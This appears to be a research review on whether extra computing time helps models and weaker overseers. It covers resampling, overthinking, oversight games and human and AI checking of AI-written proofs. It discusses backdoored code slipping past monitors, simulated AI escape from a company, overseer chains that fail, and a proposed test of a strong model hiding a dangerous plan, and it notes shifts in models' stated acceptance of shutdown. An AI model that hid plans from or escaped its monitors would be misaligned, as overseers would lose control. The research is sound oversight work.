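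*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this ceiling in real programming tasks. Models kept writing programs until one passed a standard set of tests, and the researchers then tested that program on a much more thorough set that the models hadn't seen. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program passed the standard tests, which contained only whole numbers, but wrongly rounded decimals.

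Programs that passed the standard tests were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. For several weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on its first attempt, so no number of attempts checked by the same tests could bring those models up to GPT-4o's level.

Stroebl and colleagues then found that if accepting a faulty program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, all four models they examined did best to stop after five attempts or fewer, even if the computing was free. This is because a model solves the easy tasks early, so later attempts are on hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. If mistakes are harmful enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

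The experiments covered only programming, and most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The researchers also didn't let models improve a program after it had passed. So these results show the limit for a model paired with a particular checker, and better tests would raise that limit.

When there is no test to run, a common method is to take the answer that comes up most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among thousands of attempts will almost always pick the wrong answer, which is worse than relying on a single attempt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, argue that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer rather than producing one.

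Brown and colleagues had already found a wide gap between producing a right answer and selecting it. On competition mathematics, the share of problems for which an 8-billion-parameter model produced at least one right answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when voting or a scoring model chose the final answer, the share answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

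### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to show this. In the simplest, a model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, then some irrelevant statements about probability, and has to say how many fruits there are, which is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%.

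DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell as its reasoning got longer, but this doesn't prove that the length caused the errors. Gema and colleagues set no fixed reasoning length, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Some answers may have been long because the model was already going wrong. Claude Opus 4 provides stronger evidence that length causes errors, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves.

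In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits, and study time was the best predictor. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predicted grades less well. Adding a few examples of real students with their grades largely fixed the problem.

Longer reasoning didn't always do harm. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning when the distractions were pieces of code, and models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. On logic puzzles, the results depended on the model and on who set the length of the reasoning. Gema and colleagues also asked models about being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers expressing acceptance fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3.

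Later studies found a decline in accuracy on more ordinary tasks. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, says that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then falls. The peak comes later on harder problems. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the decline began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured the accuracy of six models at successive points in their reasoning. On average, they finished between 5.6 and 13.4 percentage points below their peak accuracy. That probably overstates the harm from continued reasoning, because the researchers found the peak of each chain of reasoning separately, and the highest of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck. Most of the later steps made no difference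 to accuracy.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that is only wasteful from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. A developer can tolerate some waste but has to prevent the harmful kind. It may be best to divide a larger computing budget differently. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight models with 7 to 235 billion parameters. No method was always best, but performance kept rising with the budget when the best method was used for each budget.

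### Telling a slow climb from a ceiling

A curve that looks flat may still be rising. Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows the formula

c ≈ exp(akᵇ),

where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. When both are negative, coverage approaches 100%, but very slowly. A curve of this form through DeepSeek's results, 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, would reach 70% at 2,500 attempts and 80% at 25,000. Nobody has run that many, so this is only an illustration, but on an ordinary graph the last part would look almost level.

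*Parcae* (2026) describes a curve with a real limit. Its models think for longer by passing their work through the same layers again. The error after T passes follows

L(T) = L∞ + Ze⁻ᶻᵀ,

where Z and z are fitted numbers, so it falls towards L∞ and never goes below it. The gains ran out at about the number of passes the models had used in training. More passes wouldn't help much, though different training might.

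Researchers can try to tell the two apart by fitting a curve to the first part of the data and checking whether it predicts the rest. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) did this successfully with Jones's results on Hex. However, this test can't rule out a ceiling that appears only with more computing than anyone has tried.

An average success rate can also hide whether more attempts will help. Suppose two models each solve 1% of a set of problems on the first attempt. One has a 1% chance on every problem, so it will solve about 63% of them within 100 attempts and nearly all within 1,000. The other solves the same 1% every time and never solves the rest, however many attempts it gets. Researchers therefore need to look at results for each problem, and to measure coverage (the share of problems solved in at least one attempt) separately from the accuracy of the answers the system finally picks.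 If coverage rises while accuracy stays flat, the limit is the checker's ability to recognize correct answers.

Repeated failure can't prove that the chance of success is zero. After 10,000 independent failures on one problem, a researcher can be 95% confident only that the chance is below about 0.03% per attempt. If the chance is one in a million, the model would need about a million attempts for a 63% chance of solving the problem. For someone who can run only 10,000 attempts, such a model is hardly different from one that can't solve the problem at all.

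A more informative test is to supply whatever the model seems to lack. If it fails 10,000 times, then succeeds within ten attempts after reading one page of a textbook, it was missing knowledge rather than time. The grades task showed this on a small scale, when a few examples corrected an error that longer reasoning had made worse.

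## Have weaker AI overseers kept up with stronger systems in experiments?

Giving a weaker model more time to produce answers tests oversight only indirectly. Researchers have also had weaker models oversee stronger ones by playing games against them, judging debates and marking finished work. Most of these experiments varied the models but not the overseer's thinking time. They show how much worse oversight gets as the capability gap widens, which is the loss that extra time would have to offset. A few recent experiments did vary how long the overseer could think.

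### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had 14 language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. Nearly every model played both sides. It received one Elo rating as an overseer and another as the overseen system. If these ratings are E_G for the overseer and E_H for the system it faces, the overseer's chance of winning is

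1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the two sides have equal ratings, 24% when it is 200 points behind, 9% when it is 400 behind, and 1% when it is 800 behind.

Engels and colleagues then compared these game ratings with a measure of general ability. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected the game rating to follow a line with a plateau at each end. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a model can't play the game at all, and getting slightly better at other things doesn't help. Above a higher level, g₂, it plays perfectly and has nothing left to gain. In between, its game rating rises in a straight line:

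E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) for g between g₁ and g₂,

where E₁ is the rating on the lower plateau and α is the slope. With a slope of 0.5, an overseer that gains 100 points of general ability gains 50 in the game. If it started 400 points behind its opponent, its chance of winning rises from 9% to 12%.

One test of the idea used a version of Nim in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played one another. Their ratings showed both plateaus, with some deviations among the weaker models. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, so a player who knows this strategy and goes first can beat any opponent, however intelligent. Time can also easily replace insight in Nim, because a program that isn't given the strategy can find it by trying every continuation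 from 21 positions.

The four games meant to resemble oversight are harder. The table gives the overseer's estimated chance of success when the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's job | Ratings as general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one secret enemy among them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
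| Debate | A judge picks the true side after three rounds | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | Both sides improve, overseen systems faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseers improve, overseen systems hardly do | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is almost no oversight, since a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, though it is still much the highest score. The slopes are more encouraging, because on questions from three of the four sets, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On the fourth set, neither side's rating changed much with capability.

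In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers mainly got better at writing backdoors that worked, which they had to do before the overseer saw the code. This helps explain why the game's slopes seem to show attackers gaining more from intelligence than overseers do. Among backdoors that worked, those by more capable models were no more likely to get past the overseer. The game therefore provides little evidence that more capable systems hide things better, although its backdoors were simple and often obvious to people.

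### What the 400-point figures are worth

The strongest model in the study had a general rating of 1,377 and the weakest 1,103, a difference of 274 points. No two models were 400 points apart, so all four success rates are extrapolations from the fitted lines. In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest attackers won barely more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the overseers succeeded far more often than the extrapolated 10%.

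The games also differ from real oversight. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, which isn't the same as a model deceiving for its own reasons. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. This narrator had habits, such as making a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma the target of the AI's manipulation in 12% of the games, so the ratings partly depend on what the narrator treats as plausible. A system that can describe a convincing escape may not be able to carry one out. The Chatbot Arena ratings have a similar weakness, because people may vote for a pleasant answer over a more intelligent one.

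The games at least measure both sides on one scale, and they show that the same gap in general ability can matter a lot in one task and hardly at all in another. The speed advantage that an overseer 400 points behind would need therefore probably varies by task, and a developer would need to measure it for each kind of work.

### Chains of overseers

The 400-point figures already allow for more than one overseer. In what Engels and colleagues call *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every link has to hold. Suppose both sides' ratings rise point for point with general ability, the total gap is D, and an overseer has an advantage of A points over an equally capable opponent. With n links, the chance that all of them hold is

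[1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]⁻ⁿ.

The table works this out for a total gap of 800 points.

| Links | Overseer has a 400-point advantage | Overseer has no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

A chain helps when the task favours the overseer, because each link then has a small gap and a good chance of succeeding. Otherwise, each extra link mainly adds another chance to fail, and one link is best. Engels and colleagues found the same in their own calculations. As with amplification, the method depends on the overseer starting in a strong position and keeping it at every step.

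If extra thinking time added 100 points to the overseer's rating at each of four links, the 33% in the table would rise to 52%. But Engels and colleagues didn't vary thinking time, so their results don't show how many points it would add. They also tested only single links and multiplied the chances together. The real chain could be much weaker than they calculated if the same trick works on several overseers in a row, or if a model that got past one overseer goes on to approve the next model.

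### Weak judges and weak teachers

Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues tested debate with weak judges on language models in 2024. Engels and colleagues summarise the earlier work as finding that a judge can become more accurate by interacting with a stronger system. Such experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer unopposed. The 2024 studies used only a few models. In the 2025 games, which compared many judges, the quality of the judge mattered more than the quality of the debaters.

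In Kenton's set-up, which Engels and colleagues followed, the judge can't see the article that a question is about. This imitates a real overseer's ignorance, but it also limits what the judge could do with more time. The judge could reread the debate for a week and still not know whether a debater described the article correctly. A fairer test of whether extra time helps would let the judge look things up.

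In weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger model learns from a weaker one's flawed labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2023 that the stronger model sometimes outperforms the labels it learns from. Ansh points out that the gap was very wide, since their weakest teacher was on the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the student was GPT-4. But GPT-2 couldn't follow basic instructions well enough to question a debater or check an argument, so extra time would not have helped it. Experiments at the time could hardly combine a wide gap with an overseer able to use extra time. This has since changed, because even small models now reason at length.

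Ansh also finds it unclear how anyone could be very confident that the method works on a model that is scheming against its teachers. Ansh suggests a test in which one team trains copies of the stronger model to undermine the method, and a second team uses those copies anyway. One reader expected that no form of weak-to-strong generalisation could do well in this test, but that some kinds of scalable oversight would.

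In a more recent approach, the weak model gives criticism instead of labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak one criticises the answer, and the strong one revises it. This improved the strong model's answers, even when the criticism gave only a general direction. Good criticism helped more reliably than bad. This is easier for the overseer, since a critic can notice that a step looks odd without knowing the right answer. But the strong model decides what to do with the criticism, so the method is better suited to correcting an honest system than to catching a dishonest one.

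### Marking a stronger model's work

The simplest form of oversight is to give the weaker model finished work and ask whether it is right. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models mark one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. They compared answers to the same problems, so the gap isn't just because stronger models make their mistakes on harder questions.

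Their explanation is that weak models make surface mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason correctly from there. The result is wrong but consistent, so a checker that looks for inconsistencies finds none.

In these cases, using GPT-4o as the checker improved the strong models' results barely more than using the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither improved them by much. This is discouraging for extra time too, because it isn't obvious why a longer check would help more than a much more capable checker, unless the checkers failed mostly through haste.

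### Changing only the overseer's thinking time

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that haste was part of the problem. The researchers collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by three of the strongest models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4). Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong. Other models then marked the same steps. Because the solutions stayed the same, the researchers could change how long a checker thought without changing anything else.

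They scored the checkers on two rates, the share of correct steps a checker passes and the share of wrong steps it catches. The score is the harmonic mean of the two,

2 × passed × caught / (passed + caught),

which is low if either rate is low. This matters because weak checkers pass nearly everything. The published scores for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it passed 98% of the correct steps but caught only 10% of the wrong ones. Its average of 54% looks like guesswork, while its score of 18 out of 100 shows how little it would be worth as an overseer.

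Three of the models have low, medium and high settings for how long they reason. The table shows the effect of switching from low to high. GPT-5's figure at the low setting follows from the 12.3% improvement that Pandit and colleagues report.

| Checker | Score with little reasoning | Score with much reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | about 76 | 85.8 |

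Extra time more than made up for a sixfold difference in size, since the 20-billion-parameter model with much reasoning easily beat the 120-billion-parameter model with little. Even with extra time, neither model quite reached GPT-5's starting score. A score of 74.6 is still far from reliable oversight, since the scores for gpt-oss-120B at its highest setting imply that it missed nearly four in ten wrong steps.

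Three settings are too few to show whether the scores would have kept rising. GPT-5's mistakes were also unintentional, since nobody had asked it to hide an error where gpt-oss-20B wouldn't check.

Pandit and colleagues tried spreading the time over many quick judgements. They had gpt-oss-20B mark each solution up to 16 times at its lowest reasoning setting, but the majority vote was hardly better than marking once. They suggest that one careful reading works better than many rushed ones because a proof has to be followed in order.

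The arithmetic of voting may be part of the reason. If a quick reading catches one mistake 60% of the time and another 40%, a majority of 15 readings will catch the first 79% of the time but the second only 21%. An overseer that instead rejected a step whenever any of the 15 readings did would catch both mistakes almost every time. But if each reading also wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, this overseer would wrongly reject 54% of correct steps.

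Pandit and colleagues also found that the three strongest models were better at judging whether their own steps were correct than at getting them right, and took this as a hopeful sign that an overseer needn't be as capable as the system it checks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a checker that passed every step without reading it would judge as many steps correctly as the solver got right, so even a slightly useful checker would score higher than the solver.

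A second experiment used machine learning research, which is less tidy than mathematics. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took 1,858 descriptions of experiments from published papers and made a second version of each with a serious flaw. The typical change affected 2% of the text. A model had to pick the sounder version twice, once with each version shown first, and got credit only if it was right both times. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, compared with 25% for guessing.

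On a sample of 1,000 pairs, every model with an adjustable reasoning setting did better when it reasoned for longer, though the gains were smaller at the higher settings. Opus 5 at its lowest setting did as well as or better than most of the others at their highest, and Ebadian and colleagues conclude that more reasoning doesn't seem to make up for a weaker model. GPT-5 and the gpt-oss models showed much the same pattern in mathematics, which makes this result more believable.

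In a further test on a harder set of 896 pairs, Ebadian and colleagues told the models that one version contained a flaw. This raised accuracy, and also naming the kind of flaw, such as an unfair comparison, raised it much more. In many of the original failures, the model had noticed the problem but dismissed it as common practice or favored the flawed version for being more specific. A judge that fails this way can recognize the flaw but gives it too little weight, and may continue to do so however long it reasons.

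An overseer normally has a harder task than this, because it sees only one proposal, with no sound version for comparison. When the models scored each proposal separately, their accuracy fell by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 rated the sound version higher only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Other studies have varied how an overseer uses its computing. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) checks programs by running them on test inputs. More inputs helped every method, but helped most when a trained model chose inputs likely to distinguish right programs from wrong ones, especially on difficult problems. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), varying numbers of copies of GPT-5.4-mini oversaw GPT-5.4. With more copies, the rate of misbehaviour stayed closer to a target the developer had set, though a single overseer already came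 fairly close. This control is useful, but it doesn't measure how many bad actions the overseers could detect. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compared five systems that monitor AI agents as they work. The best two reasoned most at each checkpoint, but they were also different models from the rest.

### When the overseer makes the same mistake

More reasoning is least likely to help when the overseer and the overseen system are wrong about the same thing. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Suppose both models in the drug laboratory learned their chemistry from the same papers, which wrongly describe a by-product as harmless. The overseen system proposes a reaction that produces this by-product. The overseer works through the reaction, also concludes that the by-product is harmless, and approves. As with any gap in the overseer's knowledge, repeating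 the work won't change the verdict. The repeated agreement may make the overseer more confident, although it isn't evidence that the by-product is harmless.

To find the mistake, the overseer has to run a check that could give a different result, such as testing the by-product or consulting a source that doesn't rely on those papers. It could also ask a different kind of model. Zhou and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, which found that checking works particularly well when the two models come from different families.

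*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents a method that combines the scores of many weak checkers and learns how much weight to give each. A system built from models with about 8 billion parameters came within 1.6% of 70-billion-parameter models that chose their answers by majority vote. The gain may come partly from the checkers having different blind spots and partly from ignoring the bad checkers.

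It can be hard to tell a shared mistake from one that is just hard to spot. In the olympiad experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, perhaps because it repeated the misunderstanding that had caused them. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may just have been hard to spot.

### Does the detection rate level off?

Leong proposes a test in which a fast, weaker model oversees a slower, stronger one, and considers it the most important experiment to run. The stronger model would pursue a hidden strategy, and researchers would see whether the weaker model's detection rate levels off below 100% as its speed advantage grows. Leong also suggests hiding a dangerous plan in a series of harmless-looking actions, and varying the size of the actions along with the speed.

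Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies a weaker overseer's time while a stronger model tries to deceive it. Engels and colleagues tested overseers against models that were trying to deceive them, but didn't vary the overseers' time. Pandit and colleagues, and Ebadian and colleagues, varied the time but didn't test overseers on deception by a stronger model. Combining the two would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could save a set of backdoored programs from a strong model and have one weak model inspect them at 1, 2, 4 and up to several hundred times its normal length of reasoning.

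The range would have to be wide, as a simple model shows. Suppose three overseers each catch about 60% of the hidden flaws in one unit of thinking time. The first has a 60% chance per unit of catching any given flaw. The second has a 75% chance per unit with four-fifths of the flaws and no chance with the rest. The third is like the second, except that it has a 1% chance per unit of catching each of the remaining flaws.

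| Units of thinking time | Every flaw equally easy | A fifth invisible | A fifth very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 80% | 83% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 80% | 89% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 80% | 98% |

In an experiment that stopped at four units, the second and third overseers would both seem to have levelled off at 80%, even though one of them only needed more time. The three reasoning settings in most current models cover far too narrow a range to tell the two overseers apart.

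The researchers would also have to hold the rate of false alarms steady, since an overseer that flags everything detects every flaw. They would need very reliable labels too. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that the altered version really is worse in 86% of their pairs. Even a perfect judge might therefore score only about 90%, and a curve that flattened there would probably reflect errors in the labels rather than the judge's limits.

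If the detection rate kept climbing towards 100%, time would be closing the gap, and the remaining question would be how much of it the overseer needed. If the rate levelled off, Leong would take this as direct evidence of strategies that no speed advantage could reveal, but the overseer might only be missing something quite small. The researchers could go back to the flaws it never caught and give it a hint, as Ebadian and colleagues did. If naming the kind of flaw were enough, a checklist might help more than another thousand hours. The overseer's quality of thought would be the likely cause only if it still couldn't see the flaw when given a full explanation and unlimited time.

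They could then repeat the test with a stronger system and the same overseer. If the rate levelled off at the same point, the overseer would seem to have a fixed blind spot that people could try to fix. If it levelled off lower each time the overseen system improved, the share of dangers that the overseer can't find even with more time would be growing with the gap in ability, which would be a serious problem for Leong's fast overseer.

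## Do extra hours let people judge work beyond their expertise?

While building GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, Rein and colleagues (2023) gave skilled people a long time to answer questions outside their own fields. They got only about 34% right, although they could use the web and spent over 30 minutes on each question on average. Experts in a question's subject got about 65% right, and guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

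If people guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, a score of 34% means they knew about 12% of the answers, since 12% plus a quarter of the other 88% is 34%. By the same calculation, the experts knew about 53%.

The gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample of questions from these fields. Rein and colleagues wanted questions that a web search wouldn't answer, and selected them partly because non-experts got them wrong.

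Half an hour is also very little compared with the time the experts had already spent on their subjects. Five years of doctoral study at 2,000 hours a year is 10,000 hours, or 20,000 times as long. Half an hour with a search engine can't replace a doctorate, but a few hundred hours might get a non-expert much further. The experts also learned to answer such questions by spending time on them, but they had teachers and universities had selected them for doctoral study, so their success doesn't refute Finney's claim that an average person would never arrive at general relativity.

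### Questioning an unreliable assistant

A human overseer can also get help from an AI system, even one that is often wrong. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using a design called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model, and the experts only mark the results. In this experiment, an answer key replaced the experts.

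Ten people each answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant, then 100 different ones without it. Five of them answered exam questions from the MMLU dataset, which range from high-school to professional level. They had no time limit, but they couldn't look anything up when working without the assistant. The other five answered questions about short stories from the QuALITY dataset. They had five minutes, although the stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

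| | Exam questions | Story questions in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90% | 94% |

People working with the assistant scored higher than the assistant alone and higher than they did unaided, partly by cross-examining it. Some asked it for individual facts before showing it the whole question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Others asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether its answers contradicted each other. In the story task, they asked for a quotation and looked for it in the text.

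The people with the stories could have understood them but didn't have time to read them. When Bowman and colleagues combined the group's answers in a vote weighted by confidence, the score was 50% without the assistant and 86% with it. Other people working as a team without a time limit had scored 94%, so the assistant made up for most of the accuracy lost to the time limit. The people with the exam questions had plenty of time but lacked the knowledge to answer them, and their combined vote reached only 78% even with the assistant.

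Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group because both had beaten the assistant on their own, scoring 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories. This limits the experiment to people who need help, but also makes it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which a real overseer wouldn't. The assistant made mistakes, but it wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

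The participants were also overconfident. When the exam group's combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right only 81% of the time. Some participants knew too little to question false claims that sounded plausible, so they accepted them. An overseer with the same problem may have weeks available but not use them, because nothing seems to need more checking.

### Giving slow learners more time

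Educational psychologists have long argued about whether people can reach the same level if they get enough time. In 1963, John Carroll proposed a model of school learning in which

degree of learning = f(time spent / time needed).

One pupil may need 20 hours to learn fractions and another 100, but both learn them if they get those hours. Benjamin Bloom turned this idea into *mastery learning*, a method in which pupils move on only after passing a test on the current unit. He thought most pupils could reach a level that only the best reach in an ordinary class.

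Marshall Arlin objected that if slower pupils need extra time on every unit, either the school has to pay for more lessons or the faster pupils have to wait. Robert Slavin reviewed studies that lasted at least several weeks and found gains mainly on tests that closely followed the lessons, with little improvement on broader standardised tests.

Both objections matter for oversight. An overseer who needs five times as long on every new subject, and never gets faster at learning the next, has to spend that extra time again whenever the overseen system moves into a new field. An overseer also has to judge proposals that no lesson covered, so gains that appear only on familiar material aren't enough.

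Under Carroll's model, the time someone needs to learn a subject may be longer than a lifetime, so the model doesn't show that everyone could learn everything. The model also describes subjects that a teacher already understands. If only the AI system understands something, people would have to learn it from that system.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people what a stronger system knew. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred in a position with a worse line it had considered. They then looked for a concept, in the form of a list of numbers v, that was more strongly present at every move of the better line:

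minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every move t.

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ describe the activity inside AlphaZero's network after t moves of the better and the worse line, respectively. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and keeping it small keeps the concept simple.

This produced many candidate concepts, some already familiar to people and others useful in only one position. The researchers kept a concept if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improve, and if AlphaZero's games represented it better than human games did. The first test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 in 1,000.

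Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
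| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king so much that AlphaZero could later sacrifice its queen. The grandmaster hadn't found this idea but called it "clever" after seeing it.

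People can therefore learn from a system at least some things they hadn't worked out in a lifetime of chess. But the study had only four participants and no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles instead. The lessons may have just encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves, though Schut and colleagues think such experienced players are less likely to be influenced in this way. The researchers had also chosen the concepts partly for being teachable, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

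*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that after the lessons the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. The researchers suspect that the players fell back on strategies they knew better. The AI judges that noticed a flaw in a machine learning experiment and then dismissed it as common practice made a similar mistake. More time to find the answer would not have helped much in either case, because the players and the judges had already found it.

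The grandmasters were also learning from a system that wasn't trying to mislead them, since AlphaZero was trained only to win at chess. The study didn't test whether they could tell AlphaZero's good moves from bad ones, and it didn't vary how long they studied.

### Checking 722 mathematical manuscripts

Mathematicians now face a much larger version of this problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased AI model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but experts usually need months or years to review a major result.

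OpenAI made the first corrections within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, it withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and it revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the errors in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts found the error that led to the withdrawals.

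The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because few people can have read the rest closely so soon. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Nobody appears to have published a count of the results that independent mathematicians have confirmed.

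OpenAI had already tried ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof in February. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after hearing from experts the company thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct, but no longer believed one it had been confident about.

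Reviewers also have to check whether a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions that the list's keeper didn't know about. More hours of searching could have prevented that mistake, and the searchers wouldn't have needed to understand every step of the proofs.

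### What machine checking leaves to people

Computers now do some of the checking, since about 42% of the main results come with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

A small mismatch can make a proof worthless. Suppose someone tries to state in Lean the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and writes that for every such number n there are primes p and q with

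n − p − q = 0.

This misstates the original problem because, for the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Any large enough primes therefore satisfy the claim. If n is 100, p and q can both be 101. Lean would accept a short proof of this claim, but the original problem would remain unsolved. Someone who knows how Lean subtracts could notice the error in a minute, while someone who doesn't might reread the line for a week without seeing it.

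Some mathematical statements are far easier to check than their proofs. Anthropic says its model Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2, so a person needs only a little mathematics to know what the proof should establish. A theorem in a more abstract field may depend on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change what the theorem means.

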